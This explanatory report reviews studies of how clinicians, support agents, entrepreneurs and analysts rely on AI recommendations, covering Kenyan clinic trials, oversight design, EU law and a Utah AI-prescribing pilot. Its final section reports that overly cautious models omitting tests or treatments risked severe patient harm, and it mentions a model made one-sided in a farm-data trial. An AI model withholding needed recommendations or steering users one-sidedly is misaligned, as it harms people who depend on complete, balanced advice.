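In the first month, clinicians could see the warnings but often left them unresolved. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then introduced the coaching and comparisons, and over the next seven weeks errors were 13% lower with the tool. The timing suggests that these measures helped, but by then clinicians also had more practice and a faster tool.

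Reducing unresolved warnings is an imperfect goal, because a clinician can sometimes clear one by adding a sentence to the notes. But the warnings did track diagnostic errors, which reviewers found in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended in yellow and 21% of those that ended in green.

Clinicians who could see the warnings also began to trigger fewer of them. The share of their visits that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35%, but it didn't fall in the group that couldn't see the warnings. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or learned what the tool checked for in the notes.

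#### Did patients recover more often?

Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda reached only about 40% of patients for the follow-up.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomised trial, tested more carefully whether AI Consult affected patients. It followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which includes death and symptoms that don't go away. It occurred in 102 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI Consult and 94 (2.0%) in the group without it.

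Slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The results differ in direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others, so a clinic with sicker patients could have distorted the raw comparison. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but doesn't mention the raw result.

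The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data fit anything from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Experts again judged that clinicians with the tool recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But more specific measures, such as correct use of antibiotics for fever and diagnosis of high blood pressure, showed no improvement. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they may have been too small to detect one. Still, the results add to the suspicion that the clinicians' notes improved more than their care did.

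#### Ignoring good advice

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts, the most serious warnings, and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It judged 4% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in 28% of cases.

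Most of the 716 responses that the panel considered unjustified can't have been automation bias, because there was too little bad advice to follow. At most 82 of them concerned advice that was not clearly sound, and at most 195 followed the advice in full. By the panel's judgments, then, clinicians disregarded some or all of a sound recommendation without good reason in at least 439 of the 1,000 alerts.

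Relying too little on advice can be as serious as following a mistake. During the earlier study's first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they were not reliably visible at the time.

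Timing may explain why clinicians at Penda resisted advice that doctors in experiments might have accepted. AI Consult usually flagged a problem with something the clinician had already written down, while Qazi's participants could read a recommendation before settling on a diagnosis. Clinicians at Penda also saw up to six patients an hour, and acting on a warning took time. In the earlier study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

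### Suggested replies in customer support

A customer-support agent can often find out within the same conversation whether a suggestion worked. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. The study was not a randomised trial, but the company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

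The agents followed only 38% of suggestions on average, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *First study of whether generative AI makes human workers more efficient*, which describes an early version of the research. An agent counted as following a suggestion if they copied the text or typed something very similar. Like other field records, this figure includes people who would have done the same without the advice. It leaves out agents who took an idea from a suggestion but wrote a reply too different to count.

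Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better service. The most experienced and most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. One would expect this if the suggestions were better than a beginner's replies and slightly worse than an expert's. Suppose that 80% of suggestions would solve the customer's problem, and that, working alone, a beginner would solve it 60% of the time and an expert 90%. Suppose also that both adopt a third of the suggestions but can't tell which are good. By the formula *a*(*q* − *p*), the beginner's success rate rises by about 7 points and the expert's falls by about 3.

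Agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more, and agents followed more of them over time. The first result is only a correlation, because the agents who followed closely may have been the most eager to improve.

The researchers have stronger evidence that agents learned from the suggestions. During unexpected outages, agents who had used the assistant were still more productive than before they got it, and those with the most exposure had gained the most. The Behavioural Insights Team's participants, by contrast, went back to their usual errors as soon as they lost the model. They had consulted it once about each kind of problem, while a support agent might see a good answer to the same complaint dozens of times and watch customers respond to it.

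### A business adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a business assistant built on GPT-4 and measured the effect on revenue and profit. The assistant helped successful business owners more than struggling ones, so models don't always help weaker performers most.

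The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for the gain among successful owners, which the researchers report more cautiously.

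Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The researchers attribute the difference to which advice the owners chose to carry out, and an earlier abstract by Otis and colleagues also mentions how they carried it out as a factor. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect of access, because the researchers did not randomly assign owners to carry out particular suggestions. Owners with successful businesses may also have had more money to invest or more customers to advertise to.

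Sensible advice could hurt a business. Suppose a shopkeeper buys bread for 50 shillings a loaf and sells 100 loaves a week at 60, for a profit of 1,000 shillings. A chatbot lists several ways to attract customers, and she picks the easiest, lowering the price. At 55 shillings she sells 150 loaves. Her revenue rises from 6,000 to 8,250 shillings, but her profit falls to 750. A shopkeeper who knows her margins would reject that suggestion and perhaps take another from the same list.

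Support agents face less of this problem because the assistant suggests a reply to a particular message, and they mainly decide whether to use it. An entrepreneur gets several suggestions and needs business sense to choose among them, which a struggling owner may lack.

### How soon a mistake becomes visible

All of this advice can be checked eventually, but often not by the person who has to decide, or not in time.

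| Setting | What shows whether the advice was good | When the user can find out | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in experiments | The known diagnosis | After answering, if at all | Most doctors, if the advice was right |
| Penda's clinics | Expert review and the patient's recovery | Days later, if at all | Clinicians made fewer errors on paper, with no detectable gain for patients |
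| Customer support | Whether the problem is solved | Often within the conversation | Mainly less experienced agents |
| Kenyan businesses | Revenue and profit | Weeks or months later | Perhaps owners who were already doing well |

In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, clinical officers had about 90 patients each on average, and treatment failed for about two of them. Even if AI Consult prevented a quarter of failures, an officer could not have noticed. Patients' reactions can also mislead clinicians. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if the clinician had given them inappropriate medication (7.9%) than if all their medication was appropriate (12.3%). For example, a patient who gets the antibiotics they wanted for a cold leaves satisfied, so the clinician doesn't learn that the prescription was inappropriate.

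Profits are a similarly poor guide. If a shop's weekly profit typically varies by 30% for reasons unrelated to the advice, its owner would need about 72 weeks of accounts from before a change and 72 from after it to detect a 10% difference with reasonable confidence. She'll have changed many other things by then.

Some advice is useful because people can check it straight away, even if its results come much later. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but she got a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If the alert had been mistaken, she would have lost about a minute. The alert directed her to evidence she could interpret herself, whereas a shopkeeper advised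 to lower her prices has no similarly quick way to check the advice.

Fast feedback probably isn't enough to make people rely on advice correctly. The students in Zhang's study learned the right answer after every quiz question and still relied too little on the advice. Besides the speed of feedback, the four settings here differ in the users' training, the time they had and the consequences of a mistake, among other things. Nobody has yet given professionals the same model for the same work and varied only how soon they learn the results.

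## What helps professionals rely on model-written recommendations only when they should?

Professionals who use a model's recommendations can follow a mistaken one, as some doctors in Qazi's study did, or reject a sound one, as clinicians at Penda often did. They can also accept a model's answer to a judgement call without noticing that there was a choice, as many analysts in the farm trial did. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

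Many proposed remedies are "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people so that they think a decision through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. It also describes the usual trade-off, in which stricter versions improve decisions but people find them harder to use.

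### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors who write down their own diagnosis first can compare it with the model's, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 American doctors and a customised GPT-4. They randomly assigned sessions to two procedures. In one, 27 doctors started by giving the model the written case. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, then pasted in the case with their answers, read the model's comparison of its opinion with theirs, and revised.

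Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference of 3.0 points (95% interval: −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Deciding first took about a minute longer per case, though this could have been due to chance. Excluding the six doctors who didn't follow the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%.

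This result is discouraging, but the study didn't test whether deciding first protects people from the model's errors. Deciding first should help when the advice is wrong, and the researchers did not insert any errors. The model alone scored close to 90% and the doctors alone 75%, so doctors who relied on the model more should have done better.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) shows what happened when advice was wrong, though the advice came from software that analyses tissue images, not a language model. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw the software's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the software's side of an important threshold (25%). They corrected a mistake in 29 of those and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. Deciding first didn't prevent automation bias, although these figures can't show how much worse the bias would have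 been if the experts had seen the software's estimate first. The 38 cases are 7% of all assessments, but the rate must have been higher when the software was wrong. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Showing the model a professional's answer can also bias the model's opinion. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but they saw signs in the transcripts that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. A professional who wants an independent second opinion should leave her own view out of the prompt.

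### Showing the case for each option

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the user. Most advisory software instead recommends one answer and then gives reasons for it. For a suspicious patch of skin, an evaluative system might rule out the unlikely conditions, then list the evidence for and against melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis.

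Having the agent argue for both options is the most direct remedy for unnoticed judgement calls, because an analyst who reads a case for each of two yield measures knows there is a choice to make. The agent in the farm trial rarely made the case for the other option. An obvious test would be to repeat the trial with an agent that argues for both and see how far below 86% the agreement falls.

Explanations probably work best when they point to something the reader can check quickly, as the alert about the baby's heartbeat did at Penda. In five studies with 731 participants, reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. Umerenkov and colleagues, whose research *AI Consilium* summarises, found that a model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations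 contained significant errors.

Laying out every option without favouring any can also waste good advice. CORA, the tool that dermatology doctors used, was right more often than they were, so the doctors would have lost its most useful information if it had only listed the possible answers. A neutral list suits questions on which the evidence is balanced.

### Stating how sure the model is

Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time on all kinds of cases, while a model is right 90% of the time on half of her cases and 55% of the time on the other half. The model is right 72.5% of the time overall, so if she can't tell the two halves apart, she would do best to ignore it. If the model reliably labels its answers as confident on the first half and uncertain on the second, she can follow the confident answers and use her own judgement for the rest, which makes her right 82.5% of the time.

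Radiologists have done nearly the opposite. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study in which Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard gave 227 radiologists predictions from a chest X-ray model. The model was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure and 90% on another, but access to its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026), describing what appears to be the same research, reports that doctors often overrode the software when it was confident and often abandoned their own better judgements when it was uncertain. In the example above, a doctor who always did this would be right only 65% of the time.

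Rajpurkar proposes that the software read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they are unsure. This would save time and prevent clinicians from rejecting good advice on the easy cases. But nobody would catch the software's confident mistakes, so its confidence would have to be very reliable.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied on the AI more when they could see its confidence than they had in an earlier phase of the experiment, and their reliance better matched whether it was right. When the AI asked them questions, they also became more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones. Both comparisons are with an earlier phase, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

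### Asking for reasons

An employer could require staff to write down why they accepted a recommendation. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited in *An Experimental Comparison*, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to consider why the AI might be mistaken. But such measures, known as forcing functions, don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who didn't enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing functions have increased automation bias in some research, and that physicians can develop alert fatigue.

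In the farm trial, most of the analysts justified their choices with the agent's arguments. A form that asks "Why did you accept this?" may therefore collect the model's reasons rather than the professional's own. A question asking for the best argument against the recommendation would be harder to answer by copying, at least if the draft doesn't contain one.

Forms that ask only about acceptance also do nothing about good advice that people leave out. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for six cases each, drawn from real requests for a specialist's advice. They handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They did better when AI was available, but often left out valuable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made, and still scored below many models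 working alone. The researchers calculate that plans including those recommendations would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the AI's. A physician could mark each of the model's suggestions as accepted or rejected, and give a reason for rejecting the important ones. The study did not test this, and it would take time.

### A second reader and better training

A second reviewer helps less if both people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that half of a model's errors are obvious, so that each reader catches 90% of them, and half are subtle, so that each catches 10%. Each reader then catches half of all errors. Together they miss 41%, because 81% of the subtle errors get past both. If their misses were unrelated, they would miss only 25%. A reviewer who checks something different, such as the source data, adds more than one who rereads the same draft.

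Human review may also improve advice without making readers prefer it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, people with experience giving advice guided a model as it revised draft replies. The revised replies were less sycophantic, but raters did not consistently prefer them. A firm that judges its reviewers by client satisfaction could miss the improvements they make.

Twenty hours of training did not stop the doctors in Qazi's study from following wrong diagnoses. Knowledge of the subject seems to help somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared teaching decisions made by tutors with those made by people recruited online. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others 75.5%. When it came with the AI's reasoning alone, the groups did not differ significantly. These rates include people who would have been wrong without advice, so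 they overstate the harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Feedback on the specific tool and task does this better than general lessons about AI. Penda gave such feedback through coaching and through reports to clinicians on their own unresolved warnings.

### A memo to the cooperative's board

Suppose a model drafts a memo recommending that the farming cooperative's board extend the advisory service because farms that use it produce 5% more per hectare. As in the earlier example, these farms produce only about 1% more per unit of cost, and the board wants an improvement of at least 3–4%. A memo that gives only the per-hectare figure may contain no mistakes, but the board can't see from it that the decision depends on which measure it uses.

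Turner suggests instructing the agent to make such choices explicit and to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner also wants to be able to say how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. For this memo, the division of work could look like this:

| Part of the memo | What the draft should show | What the analyst should record | What a reviewer can check |
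|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | Each figure with its margin of error and the data and code behind it | Which figures she reproduced | One important figure, recalculated from the data |
| Choice of measure | Both results, 5% and 1%, with the case for each measure | Which measure she preferred before opening the draft, and why | Whether her reason concerns the members' needs, and whether the memo gives both results |
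| Recommendation | What would reverse it | What she changed, and which suggestions she rejected | Whether she had good reasons for rejecting them |

The analyst has to write her note on the measure before she reads the draft, because afterwards neither she nor the reviewer can easily separate her reasons from the model's. The reviewer should likewise see the question and the list of choices before the recommendation. After seeing both results, they may decide that the board should make the choice. The memo could then recommend extending the service if members are mainly short of land, and ending it if they are mainly short of cash.

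Recording every choice this carefully would use up much of the time the model saves. If weighting farms by size only changes the estimate from 5% to 4.8%, a footnote is enough. The full procedure is worthwhile when a defensible alternative would reverse the recommendation.

Even a careful reviewer can't tell from one memo whether analysts are deferring to the model. Herdağdelen and colleagues call for ways to measure deference, and a firm could adapt their coin flip by randomising which option the draft favours when both are sound, while always showing the other. If analysts choose the favoured option about half the time, the draft isn't influencing their choices. A rate of 86% would mean that the notes and signatures are doing little to prevent deference.

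### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of "automation bias" and can disregard or override the output. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit among the high-risk uses. The rules would cover a model's shortlist of job applicants, but probably not a memo about a farm advisory service.

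The high-risk rules don't take effect until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Lawmakers postponed them in May 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time.

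Awareness may not achieve much, since Qazi's doctors followed errors despite their training. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They write that companies tell users to review and double-check but give them almost no tools for doing so, and that long use of automation weakens the skills that checking requires. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but the trials in medicine and data analysis support its first claim.

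Professionals already have duties that bear on their use of AI recommendations. In American medicine, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers remain responsible for work they do with AI, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In finance, the regulator FINRA reminded brokers in 2024 that its existing rules, including those on supervising staff, apply when firms use AI. These duties establish who is responsible for a bad recommendation, but they help less when a memo looks sound and nobody has noticed the choice of measure.

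### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes it as one of three new pilots in the state, with the others covering prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physician oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

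In the first stage, the AI advises and a physician decides. After that, the AI decides and physicians audit its decisions afterward. Automation bias can then no longer lead a physician to approve a bad prescription, but nobody can stop a bad prescription before it is issued.

Finding no bad prescriptions in the first stage would be only modest evidence of safety. If physicians find none among 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none among 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. Both figures assume that physicians recognise every bad prescription. If they miss half, perhaps because they see the AI's choice before making their own, the limits double. Utah could test this by having some physicians prescribe for the same patients without seeing the AI's choice. The risks are fairly small because the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

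The contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and adds safeguards that don't depend on anyone's vigilance. Nolla can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and it can't sell patients' data. It must also label advertisements and disclose any deal to recommend a product. Experiments on chatbots that promote products suggest that such disclosure will do little by itself. Liability gives the company a reason to prevent mistakes that patients and physicians would miss.

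### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or always agree with them, and to express uncertainty where it matters. On legal, medical and financial questions, the models should give useful information, briefly note their limitations and refer people to a professional where appropriate.

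Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should give frank advice that fits the person's situation and is motivated by care rather than defensive caution. Claude should be open about how confident it is, and should not flatter people or encourage reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. The document also treats unhelpful answers as having real downsides.

A model can fall short of these aims. A firm's own instructions to the model can also undo or reinforce what the developer intended, much as the researchers' instructions made Claude one-sided in the farm trial.

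### When safeguards do harm

Cautious advice can be dangerous when it leaves out care that a patient needs. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, then checked which ones the models recommended. Depending on the model, following the recommendations risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or treatment. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst model. Physicians who get no advice rarely do nothing, so the 37% doesn't measure the harm from a model refusing to answer. But a developer that tried to make a model safer by having it recommend less could easily make patients worse off. Asking for complete recommendations improved the general-purpose models but made specialised medical tools worse.

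Safeguards on the human side involve a similar trade-off. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, CORA's advice led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 17 right ones. A safeguard that prevented all 17 bad changes would still lower their accuracy if it also prevented more than 17 of the corrections, or about 15%. If abandoning a right answer did five times as much harm as missing a correction, though, the safeguard could prevent up to 85 of the 110 corrections without doing more harm than good.
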